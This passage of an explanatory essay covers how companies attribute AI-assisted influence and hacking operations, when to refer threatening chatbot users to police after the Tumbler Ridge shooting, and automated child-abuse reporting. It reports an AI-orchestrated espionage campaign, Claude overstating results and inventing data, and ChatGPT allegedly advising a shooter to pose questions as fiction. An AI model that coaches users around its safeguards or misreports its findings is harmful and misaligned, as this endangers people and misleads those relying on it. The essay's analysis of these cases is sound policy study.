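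OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether two groups of X accounts belonged to the same operation. One group posted ChatGPT-generated text and cartoons against US tariffs, and the other falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked users' data. Accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. This would be weak evidence of a link if thousands of ordinary people had also quoted the post, so OpenAI checked the accounts that quoted it, and all of them looked fake. It concluded that the two groups were probably one operation. An account in the tariffs group had also shared images used by an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI considered this too little evidence to link the group to that operation conclusively. OpenAI had a stake in the result because the data-leak posts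 attacked the company, which is a good reason for an outsider to repeat the check.

Linked accounts may have different operators, because people buy and sell accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably as stock for later use. If the producer sold them to 50 buyers, the accounts would all share traces of their creation, but those traces wouldn't identify any buyer. Logins and payments after the sale would be better evidence of who operates each account.

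To name a group, investigators need evidence that ties the operator to an identity outside the platform. The people behind three Iranian operations used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide a user's location, but repeatedly told Claude where they worked. Their documents carried official footers, and Anthropic found public sources that confirmed some of their roles. It is important that these kinds of evidence agreed, because users can lie to a chatbot.

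Content that helps a government doesn't prove that the government ordered it. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news that favoured the Awami League party and sometimes matched Indian interests, but Anthropic found no proof that the party or any state was involved. It did link, with high confidence, a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator's master instructions named senior officials as the intended recipients, and the operator paid for the network of fake accounts. A contractor hoping to win government work might do the same, so these two facts alone wouldn't prove the link. Anthropic may have more evidence that it hasn't published.

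### Confidence and rival explanations

Suppose investigators are 99% sure that some accounts are linked. If the accounts are linked, the investigators are 95% sure that one operator runs them. If that is true, they are 90% sure that the operator works for a particular firm, and if that is also true, they are 60% sure that the firm was acting for a state. The chance that all four claims are true is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 51%. A headline that blames the state would have only about an even chance of being right, although most of the investigation was sound.

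Companies usually express confidence in words. Anthropic had only low confidence that a user who tracked Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security and not part of a state agency. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one operation as "apparently" from the Philippines and others as "potentially linked" with Russia and Iran. US intelligence agencies have a written standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, in which "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80% and "confidence" refers to the quality of the evidence and reasoning. Readers can't assume that a company uses the words this way unless it says so.

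To test an attribution, investigators list the plausible alternatives and look for evidence that fits one much better than the others. Activity during Chinese office hours makes a Chinese operator more likely than a French one. But it hardly helps distinguish a state agency from a private contractor in the same city, because both would keep similar hours. Someone imitating a Chinese operator could also keep those hours.

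Imitators can also learn a group's habits from threat reports. Meta noticed that some advertisements in 2026 used the same redirects and location filters as Doppelganger, a long-running Russian influence campaign. Meta had described those methods publicly in 2023 and 2024, so anyone could have copied them. A shared contractor is harder to fake. Meta found that Doppelganger and a recent network run by ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by the Moscow city government, had outsourced work to the same one. But a contractor may have several clients who don't work together.

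AI has made fluency and technical skill weaker clues to who is behind an account. One operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to write to people in Syria in the regional dialect, so fluency is now weak evidence of who wrote a message. An AI company has an advantage here because it also sees the language the instructions were written in. Anthropic also describes a single French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14, a campaign that would once have required a team.

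That activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let customers' software use Claude, and mixed the attack traffic with the key owners' traffic. An investigator who looked only at the account holder's name would have blamed a victim. As with hijacked social media accounts, the investigator needs to check whether the login addresses, working hours or type of request suddenly changed.

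### What Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The companies often stop short of blaming a state, even when an operation served its interests:

| Operation | Who ran it, according to the company | What the company didn't name or establish |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian pages aimed at France and Africa (Meta) | Foreign freelancers, likely working for Russian individuals | Whether a state directed them |
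| Posts against US data centres (OpenAI) | Likely staff of a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments | The company's name |
| Posts against US tariffs (OpenAI) | Users likely in China who supported the ruling party's interests | Which institution they belonged to |
| Tracking of Uyghurs in Syria (Anthropic) | Probably a contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) | The contractor's name |

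Meta gives precise figures for accounts, followers and advertising. It also shares technical traces of influence operations in a public repository, which helps others find related activity. But it often explains its attribution in a single phrase, such as "links to individuals in Russia", so outsiders can't judge how strong those links are. The operators of the pro-Russian pages in the table spent about $21,400 on advertisements. They paid mostly in US dollars, which reveals little about where they were.

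OpenAI explains more of its reasoning. The people who attacked data centres wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and uploaded a report on how to run social media accounts without being caught. In February 2026, OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort by Chinese law enforcement largely from one user's requests, including some to edit status reports (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026)). Documents like these can be excellent evidence, but someone reporting to a superior has an obvious reason to make a programme sound large and successful.

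Anthropic names more of the organisations it blames and publishes technical traces for many cases. It sees people planning an operation and writing its material, but not what happens once the operation goes live. A social network sees the live activity but not the preparation, so the two kinds of company can check each other's conclusions if they share the underlying evidence.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

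In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) presents the hackers, whom the company named GTG-1002, as a Chinese state-sponsored group. In a shorter summary published under the same title, Anthropic more cautiously calls this an assessment made "with high confidence". Anthropic doesn't explain in either document why it blamed China.

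One security consultant complained that the company hadn't given defenders any technical trace or "attribution hint" (The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*), and another called the announcement a marketing stunt (heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*). Such traces, known as indicators of compromise, include the attackers' tools and the addresses of their computers. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can use them to check whether the same campaign hit them. Outsiders could also compare the addresses with records of earlier attacks, though the addresses alone wouldn't reveal who employed the hackers.

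Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the missing reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he couldn't disclose everything, and that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs.

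The working hours and the holiday suggest the hackers were in China, but they fit a private firm as well as a government office. The choice of targets is also weak evidence of state sponsorship, since a contractor might steal the same secrets to sell to the state. The case for state sponsorship therefore depends mostly on the overlap with earlier hackers. Anthropic may well be right, but the public can't check that overlap, and CyberScoop doesn't name any recipient of the private data who confirmed the attribution.

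Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. The choice looks less strange now, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported other users in China who took the same risk. Those reports are only modest support, because they also rely on the companies' own attributions. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China doesn't support hacking, which doesn't address the evidence (*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*).

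### When a score or first judgement became proof

A score from a bot-detection program can seem to prove more than it does. Botometer, which many researchers used to find automated accounts (bots) on Twitter, examined more than 1,000 features of an account and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Researchers commonly counted anything above 0.5 as a bot, according to *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*. One version had an AUC of 0.99, which means that a randomly chosen bot got a higher score than a randomly chosen person 99% of the time. But a high AUC doesn't show that 0.5 is the right threshold. If every person scored 0.6 and every bot 0.7, the AUC would be a perfect 1, yet a researcher using 0.5 would count every person as a bot.

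Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, spent three months collecting an automatic bot-detection tool's scores for 4,134 accounts that they already knew to be either bots or people. The scores were imprecise, especially for accounts not in English, and they varied enough over time to cause errors even with a cautious threshold. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser concluded that most studies using the tool would unknowingly count many people as bots, and some bots as people.

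*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* goes further and argues that bot studies based on Botometer had measured the tool's mistakes. Test data may have hidden the problem. MIT researcher Zachary Schutzman and his colleagues got about 99% accuracy on one public dataset with a very simple model, according to Fast Company Middle East, so the bots in that dataset may be unusually easy to recognise. Even a correct Botometer score wouldn't identify the operator, since people also run bots that post weather forecasts.

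In 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund think tank, launched Hamilton 68, a public dashboard that showed what about 600 Twitter accounts were promoting. The Alliance linked the accounts to Russian influence efforts but kept the list secret. Some accounts were openly pro-Russian and others amplified similar themes, but journalists often attributed the results to Russian bots. In 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal emails in which Twitter staff, who had reconstructed the list, objected that it contained many ordinary users. The Alliance replied that it had never claimed Russia controlled every account and that the press had misread the dashboard. The dashboard was easy to misread because its list combined accounts that shared a theme with accounts that might share an operator.

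Twitter also misattributed accounts, even though it had access to private account data. In 2019 it removed 228 accounts from its public archive of a Russian troll operation after linking them to Venezuela instead. The accounts could still have been fake, so the correction didn't mean Twitter was wrong to suspend them. Companies also refine attributions without changing the country. According to Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), the company updated its attribution of a persistent Iranian operation to a group called Endless Mayfly.

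Investigators now use language models in this work, which creates a new risk that they will trust an automated answer. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data on GTG-1002. In the same report, Anthropic says Claude had often overstated its findings to the hackers and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that didn't work. It doesn't say how often its analysts had to correct Claude. An analyst can safely let a model search millions of records for shared addresses, but should check the original records before relying on a match.

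### Closing accounts without naming anyone

Meta bans influence networks for deception and coordination, regardless of their political message or whether they are foreign or domestic. So it needs to show that fake accounts worked together, but not who paid for them. Its software usually blocks ads from the Doppelganger network before anyone sees them.

A company may need to know very little about who runs an account before banning it. In a Kenyan case, someone had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Anthropic banned the account without knowing who the person was or which organisation was responsible. The instructions were direct evidence of deception. A social network would have seen only the tweets. Real supporters might also have copied such tweets from a template, so the network would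 have needed evidence that the accounts were fake or run by the same operator.

The earlier rule for weighing the harm from each possible mistake, which in one example allowed a ban at about 83% certainty, explains the different standards. Suppose that, once a company has closed the accounts, staying silent about a suspected government does 10 units of harm but a false public accusation does 1,000. The company should then name the government only if it is more than 99% sure. Silence may do more harm if voters or other platforms need a warning, but the company can warn them by publishing the accounts' behaviour and technical traces without naming a sponsor.

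### Checks before publication or a government briefing

A second analyst should examine the original records before reading the first analyst's conclusion, for the same reason that a reviewer shouldn't see the software's score first. She should then consider whether a stolen account, a shared supplier or an imitator could explain the evidence. If one of these explains it as well as the first analyst's conclusion does, the company should make a weaker claim.

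Reviewers also need to check the wording. In the GTG-1002 case, a reviewer could have asked why Anthropic stated as fact in the full report what it called an assessment in the summary. Anthropic also wrote in the summary that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

An outside peer is most useful if they have evidence of their own. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved. The value of outside support is less clear for S2T, a surveillance company. Anthropic says its findings independently corroborate a 2023 investigation by journalists, because the system it found resembled one in a leaked S2T brochure. If that resemblance also helped Anthropic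 identify the company, the two findings aren't fully independent. The peer should trace each important fact to its original source.

Reviewers should also consider who the details could harm. Anthropic's report on one Chinese hacking group describes two operators as undergraduates and gives their field of study, the region of their university, and one student's past internship and job search. Classmates might recognise them. Defenders need the group's methods and addresses, but it's hard to see how they would use a student's employment history.

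In a confidential briefing, a company can show officials evidence that it can't publish, but the people it names usually have no chance to reply. Meta says that intelligence it shared during a joint operation against scammers contributed to 63 arrests. Because the consequences can be this serious, a briefing should give a separate confidence level for each claim and include the best alternative explanation. The company should also record who received the briefing so that it can send them corrections, since it can't correct a private briefing for everyone at once, as Twitter could with its public archive.

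## When should a company report a user to the police over a threat of violence?

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before taking her own life, according to Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI*. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account because of conversations about gun violence, but it didn't tell the police.

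### The account OpenAI closed in June 2025

In a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained why the company had banned the user's account but not reported her to the police (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account, and people then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They did not refer her because OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

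Van Dort (2026) notes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. Requiring a person to confirm every ban would therefore have changed nothing. The dispute is about the standard the reviewers had to apply and who had the final say.

The Next Web (2026) reports that some of the reviewers recommended telling the police, but OpenAI's leadership overruled them. Survivors who sued in September claim that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, made the decision. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). His denial does not settle whether someone else overruled the reviewers.

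Families began suing in April, days after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia and the local school district sued on 21 September. By then, 37 other US lawsuits had been filed over the shooting, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. No court has decided whether OpenAI is legally responsible.

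Outsiders can't judge the original decision because they haven't seen the conversations. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* that the province asked to see them and OpenAI refused. Mother Jones magazine has reported that ChatGPT described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised the shooter to present her questions as fiction. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) treats these details as allegations.

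The ban itself achieved little. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

### Credible and imminent

OpenAI's standard requires a threat to be both credible and imminent. A threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if an attack may come soon. In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, so even a reviewer who had foreseen it exactly could have concluded that it wasn't imminent.

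Requiring a threat to be imminent makes sense for an emergency call, where an officer has to reach someone right away. But police can do more when they have time. They can talk to the person and the family and find out whether there are guns in the house. In Canada, they can ask a judge to let them remove a person's weapons for safety reasons, even if the person hasn't been convicted of a crime.

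The argument for a strict standard is that a distant attack is much harder to predict than an imminent one. Many people write about violence in anger, as fiction or out of curiosity, and almost none of them will ever hurt anyone. A strict standard keeps their conversations private and leaves time for other kinds of help. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, objected mainly to how OpenAI had applied its standard. He told The Logic that assessments of credibility and imminence could prevent tragedies "if properly administered".

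OpenAI had started to change its approach before the shooting. According to O'Leary, it brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to refine its criteria, and such experts now help with difficult cases. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before OpenAI will consider a referral. After meeting Canadian ministers, the company promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025.

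OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still describes the standard as an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so the company has changed the evidence it requires more than the wording. If an account can meet the standard eight months before an attack, "imminent" apparently now means that violence could happen at any time, not that it is about to happen.

It is harder to estimate how many harmless users a company would report to the police under the new standard than to say in hindsight that one would have reported a killer. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Solomon asked Altman to have OpenAI re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year. Counting the accounts that qualified under the new standard but not the old one would show whether the change adds ten reports or ten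 thousand, a difference that matters a great deal in judging the new standard.

OpenAI's regular figures in *Trust & transparency* don't include how many referrals it made to the police over violence on its own initiative. For the first half of 2026, they list 126,597 reports of child exploitation and 28 emergency requests, in which an authority asks the company for data. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one.

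Other large companies use similarly broad standards. Meta's policy is to work with law enforcement when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. Google may give information to the authorities if it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm, citing school shootings as an example. Neither standard requires the harm to be imminent, but such short statements reveal little about how reviewers decide. Bruno (2026) argues in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that the public can't tell whether a safety system works if nobody outside the company can examine its threshold.

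### When the law allows or requires a report

US law lets companies report threats but generally doesn't require them to. Under 18 U.S.C. 2702, a company that carries or stores communications for the public normally may not voluntarily give the contents to the government. One exception applies if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Congress removed "immediate" before "danger" in 2002, so the danger needn't be immediate, but the need to disclose must still be urgent.

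The exception is harder to apply to a case like Tumbler Ridge, partly because it isn't settled whether the law covers conversations with a chatbot. The law also defines a governmental entity as a US federal, state or local one, so the exception for message contents doesn't clearly cover a report sent straight to Canadian police. O'Leary gave neither as a reason for the decision in 2025. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI's privacy policy at the time also allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public.

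Some people compare AI companies to therapists, who in California have had a duty to protect potential victims since the state supreme court's *Tarasoff* decision in 1976. Law professor Bryan Choi says in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* that a chatbot doesn't have the same "special relationship" with a user. Fordham University professor Chinmayi Sharma adds that therapists are licensed and trained to assess threats. California also limits the therapist's duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, while OpenAI, under its new standard, may now refer a user who hasn't named anyone.

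In the EU, a company that hosts users' content does have a duty to report. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires it to promptly inform the authorities if it learns of anything that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, whether the crime has already happened, is under way or is likely to happen. The company must also hand over all relevant information it has. The article does not require the threat to be imminent, and suspicion is a lower standard than belief. If the Tumbler Ridge reviewers considered the user a credible risk, as British Columbia's complaint alleges, a hosting company in the EU with the same evidence would have found it hard to justify not reporting the user. It is less certain how far a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content.

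Canada has no such duty yet. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This test doesn't mention imminence either.

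Companies would have to tell the commission their criteria for reporting users to the police, how many reports they made, which agencies received them and in what circumstances. The public version would leave out the circumstances and anything else that could harm an investigation. These disclosure duties would be binding, but the guidelines only describe when a company "should" notify the police. The bill also doesn't require companies to disclose how many reports turned out to be groundless, although later regulations could. The number of reports alone wouldn't show whether they had stopped attacks or sent police to harmless people, such as novelists.

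Neither the Canadian bill nor Article 18 requires a company to search for threats. A company could therefore reduce the number of reports it must make by looking less carefully, which is a weakness of any duty that depends on what the company knows.

Bill C-34 would probably apply to ChatGPT and Claude, but Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* identifies one uncertain condition: a regulated chatbot must be able to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. A House of Commons committee was still studying the bill on 1 December, when Marc Miller, the responsible minister, said he was open to amendments, according to HeadTopics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns* (2026). The bill must still pass both houses of Parliament.

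### What over-reporting costs

In an invented example, 10,000 accounts a year reach a company's threat specialists, and 20 of them belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict standard, the specialists refer 15 of those 20 and 2% of the other accounts. Under a looser standard, they refer 18 of the 20 and 10% of the others.

| Standard | Future attackers referred | Other people referred | Share of referrals that concern a future attacker |
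|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15 | about 200 | 7% |
| Looser | 18 | about 1,000 | 2% |

Under the looser standard, the company reports three more attackers and about 800 more people who wouldn't have hurt anyone. If police stop one in three of the attackers they hear about, the extra reports prevent one attack. Many people would accept that tradeoff if each report led to a quiet conversation at the door, but it is much less attractive if officers arrive with their guns drawn.

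Sending armed police to someone's home can be deadly. In 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot Andrew Finch dead on his doorstep after a hoax caller described a killing and a hostage-taking at his address. A company could also send officers to the wrong house by mistake. People in distress are at particular risk. About one in five of the people US police shot dead between 2015 and 2024 had shown signs of mental illness, according to The Washington Post's database. Most visits end without violence, so this figure doesn't measure the risk of an average visit, but it is a good reason for a company to mention in its report if the user seems to be in a crisis.

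Referrals also take police time. If each takes ten hours, police would spend about 10,000 hours a year on them under the looser standard in the example, instead of 2,000. Officers who find nothing in 98 cases out of 100 may take the next report less seriously. Bruno believes a rule to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police.

The loss of privacy affects far more people than those the company reports. Users may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts if they fear a visit from the police, and some of them would have accepted its advice to seek help. If the looser standard led a fifth of the future attackers in the example to keep quiet, the specialists would refer about 14 of the 20, fewer than under the strict standard. Nobody has measured this effect. Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. Chinmayi Sharma warns that monitoring tools could flag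 members of minority groups more often.

Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, prioritizes more openness about companies' rules over more reports to the police. Openness would help the public correct bad rules, but a company would still have to decide what to do about each account it reviews.

The police aren't always the best people to contact. OpenAI may notify parents with linked accounts if a teenager shows signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Under the Canadian bill, a chatbot would have to break off a conversation if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service with a person available at that moment. These measures suit a frightened user who wants help better than someone hiding a plan. A relative might also be the intended victim, as Van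 Rootselaar's mother and half-brother were.

### False alarms in schools

Some of the few data on what happens after software reports people's private writing come from schools. Many US school districts pay companies such as Gaggle to scan what pupils write on school accounts. In 2025 the Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had alerted the district to nearly 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials considered almost two thirds of them non-issues, including more than 200 from homework.

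That share can't serve as an estimate for police referrals by an AI company. Gaggle also looks for nudity, drugs and self-harm, and in one false alarm it flagged pictures by photography students. Its alerts go to school staff, who can often settle the matter by talking to a pupil they know, so sending alerts on weak evidence makes sense. A company that reports only cases its specialists have examined might do much better. But it might do worse, because real attackers are rarer than pupils with any of these problems and the company can't ask the person what they meant.

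The causes of the mistakes are more likely to carry over from school accounts to chatbots. Pupils write essays and tell jokes on their school accounts, and adults do the same with chatbots. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told TechCentral.ie that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist working out a fictional murder from someone planning a real one.

The Associated Press also described a case in which the law left no room for judgment. A 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat with classmates who had teased her about her appearance. Monitoring software flagged the joke, and state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Officers arrested her the same day. Her mother said they strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. Anyone who read the whole chat could have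 seen that she wasn't planning violence, but reading it would have protected her only if the school had been free not to report the joke.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospital admissions, about one for every seven alerts. Some of these pupils may have urgently needed care, but the admissions show that an alert can quickly have severe consequences even when nobody is accused of a crime.

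### What a threat specialist looks for

Threat assessment means judging whether a person is moving towards violence. US Secret Service researchers distinguish between making a threat and posing one. Many people who make threats never act on them, and some attackers never threaten their victims directly, though they often tell somebody else about their plans. Specialists call telling somebody else "leakage", and a conversation with a chatbot may be a new form of it.

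A reviewer who searches only for an explicit threat may therefore miss the most dangerous users. Specialists look for a combination of signs and for changes over time:

| Sign | What a conversation may reveal | What the company usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Questions about a building, a timetable or earlier attacks | Visits to the place |
| Means | Questions about a particular weapon | Whether the person has access to it |
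| Fixation | A return to the same person or place for weeks | Stalking or earlier complaints to the police |
| Desperation | Goodbyes, or a belief that no other way is left | A recent dismissal, break-up or death |
| Protection | Plans for next month, or willingness to accept help | Relatives, friends or doctors already involved |

A single sign is rarely strong evidence that a user is planning violence. A hunter might ask about shotguns, or a novelist about school timetables, but someone who asks about both, complains about the same school for a month and then says goodbye to friends is much more worrying. Barez also argues that a credible threat can be recognised only from patterns across several sessions. In its April policy, OpenAI says that its reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and behaviour over time, and that serious cases go to a deeper investigation with "structured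 criteria", which the policy doesn't list.

The specialist should continue the assessment even if the user says the conversation is fiction. They can check whether the story has characters and a plot, whether the questions are about a real school in the user's town, and whether the user wants to know what would work in reality.

Specialists who assess threats normally have more information than a transcript. In a 2004 study by Dewey Cornell and colleagues, staff at 35 schools in Virginia assessed 188 threats by pupils and judged about 70% of them to be passing expressions of anger or jokes that they could resolve quickly. The staff could interview the pupil and any witnesses. A company can't, so its specialist can only decide whether someone with more information should take over. The best argument for reporting before the company is sure is that the police may already know about a gun or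 an earlier complaint (see the last column of the table).

### Separating the ban from the referral

The decision to report a user to the police depends mainly on what the user may do next, so it needs a specialist in assessing threats. One reviewer can decide on a ban by comparing the conversation with the company's rules, because a ban depends mainly on what the user has already done.

Whether to ban a user and whether he is dangerous are questions that often have different answers. A user who asks a chatbot to write dozens of insulting messages with vague threats may deserve a ban but pose little danger. Another user may write, without breaking any rule, that he is terrified he will kill his brother tonight. He needs help immediately, and closing his account would cut off a conversation that might be keeping him calm.

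The threat specialist should read the conversation before learning whether the first reviewer wants a ban, because the company may otherwise assume a ban solves the problem. A ban doesn't prevent a physical attack, as the case of the journalist under the bullseye showed, and it can make the company lose track of the person. If the specialist wants to involve the police, the company should ask them whether closing the account at that moment could make things worse. It should also preserve the evidence. The Canadian bill would require social media companies to keep removed content that incites violence for a year, but its rules for chatbots don't include a similar requirement.

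A second specialist could review every account that the first one decides not to refer. In the earlier example, a specialist using the strict standard misses five of the 20 attackers. If a second specialist with the same skill caught three quarters of those five, only about one would be missed. The number of other people referred would rise from 200 to about 400, still far fewer than the 1,000 under the looser standard. At half an hour per account, the second review would take about 4,900 hours a year, roughly the work of three people. The gain would be smaller in practice because the two specialists would make some of the same mistakes.

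None of this helps if a manager can overrule the specialists, as the lawsuits allege happened in June 2025. A company could let any trained specialist make an urgent referral, and require a second specialist to agree before anyone cancels it. Lawyers could still advise on what the company may disclose, but they and the communications staff shouldn't judge how dangerous a person is. The company should also record who made the final decision and why. Such a record would have settled the argument between Kwon and the plaintiffs about Lehane's role.

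### What the police need to know

A report that says only that a user "discussed gun violence" gives officers little to act on. A usable one would contain:

- the user's name, contact details and likely location, with a note on how the company knows each of them
- the user's exact words, with dates and enough of the surrounding conversation to show whether they were part of a joke, a story or a plan
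- any named target, weapon or date, and a clear statement if there is none
- the specialist's reasons for concern, kept apart from the facts, and the best innocent explanation
- signs of suicidal thoughts or mental illness that should affect how officers approach the person
- whether the company has closed the account, and any other accounts the user may have
- the telephone number of someone at the company who can answer questions at any hour

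A location derived from a user's internet addresses may identify only a region, and a VPN can put it in the wrong country. British Columbia's complaint states that OpenAI held a general location of this kind for the shooter, along with the shooter's name, email address and internet addresses. Officers should confirm an address before they visit it, and the company's report should make clear that the company hasn't done so.

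A report to the police should distinguish what the user wrote from what the chatbot wrote. If the chatbot mentions a detail about weapons unprompted and the user doesn't respond, that detail is weak evidence about the user. The report rarely needs to include the complete chat history, which may contain medical problems, other people's secrets and years of unrelated questions. The company can preserve the rest in case a court orders its disclosure.

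The user may never learn about a mistaken report and normally has no way to appeal it. Under the Canadian bill, social media companies that notify a user about action on flagged content may not reveal that they reported it to the police. This secrecy protects investigations, but it also makes it more important that the company correct its own mistakes. If the company later learns that an intruder wrote the messages or that they came from a published story, it should tell every agency that received the report. It should also ask the police what they found. Otherwise it can't tell how many of its referrals were justified.

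## What happens when child-abuse reports are sent without a person looking at them?

In October 2020, Google's software flagged about 220 suspected child abuse videos in Stephen Johnson's cloud storage. It sent them in 19 reports to the US clearing house NCMEC, and nobody at Google opened any of the files first. NCMEC's computers ran some checks and forwarded the reports to a police task force, also without human involvement. Thomas Sullivan, a detective in Washington, D.C., was the first person to look. He opened three or four videos in December and found that the software had flagged them correctly. Judge Pan (2026) gives this account in *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson*, the decision that upheld Johnson's conviction.

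About a dozen people at OpenAI read the Tumbler Ridge shooter's posts before the company decided not to call the police. Companies report suspected child abuse material much more readily, because US law requires it and software can recognise a known file without interpreting its contents.

### The route from company to police

*Reporting requirements of providers* (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires a company to report apparent child sexual exploitation as soon as reasonably possible after it gains "actual knowledge" of it. Since 2024 the duty has also covered the online enticement and sex trafficking of children. The U.S. Code (2022) expressly exempts companies from any duty to monitor users or their messages, and the current version keeps that rule. The exemption also protects prosecutions, because if the government forced companies to search, a court could treat them as its agents and require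 a warrant for every scan.

The penalties encourage companies to report when in doubt. Under the U.S. Code, a company with at least 100 million monthly users can now be fined up to $850,000 for a first deliberate failure to report and $1 million for later ones, up from $150,000 and $300,000 in 2022. Another provision shields companies from most lawsuits over the reports they make, so a mistaken report carries little legal risk.

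A report normally passes through four stages:

1. Software or a user finds a suspicious file or conversation.
2. The company sends NCMEC a CyberTip, usually with the files, the account details and a note on whether an employee has opened each file.
3. NCMEC works out where the user probably is, compares the files with those it already knows, and makes the report available to the police there.
4. The police examine the report, ask the internet provider who was using the connection, and may seek warrants for the account and the home.

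NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million files, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. All but about 170,000 of the reports came from companies, and five companies sent more than three quarters of those. About 77% concerned users outside the United States. NCMEC identified more than 53,000 reports, roughly one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

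Meta says Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million CyberTips in the fourth quarter of 2025, or about 28,000 a day. More than 2 million concerned photos and videos of abuse, and about 660,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children, such as an adult asking a child for sexual pictures. Hash matching can find many of the photos and videos, but it can't interpret a conversation.

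The last two stages can go wrong even when the software is right. *United States of America v. Nico Aaron Lowers* (Thacker, 2026) describes an investigation that began in September 2019, when somebody uploaded 156 files to Google Drive, all of which matched known abuse material. NCMEC placed the internet address in Bedford County, Virginia, where the sheriff's office left the report untouched for half a year. The provider's records then pointed to a house in another city. Thirteen months after the upload, police there searched the home of a couple with two children, seized ten devices and found nothing. The uploader was the couple's 21-year-old son, who had moved out.

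### Why it matters who opened the file first

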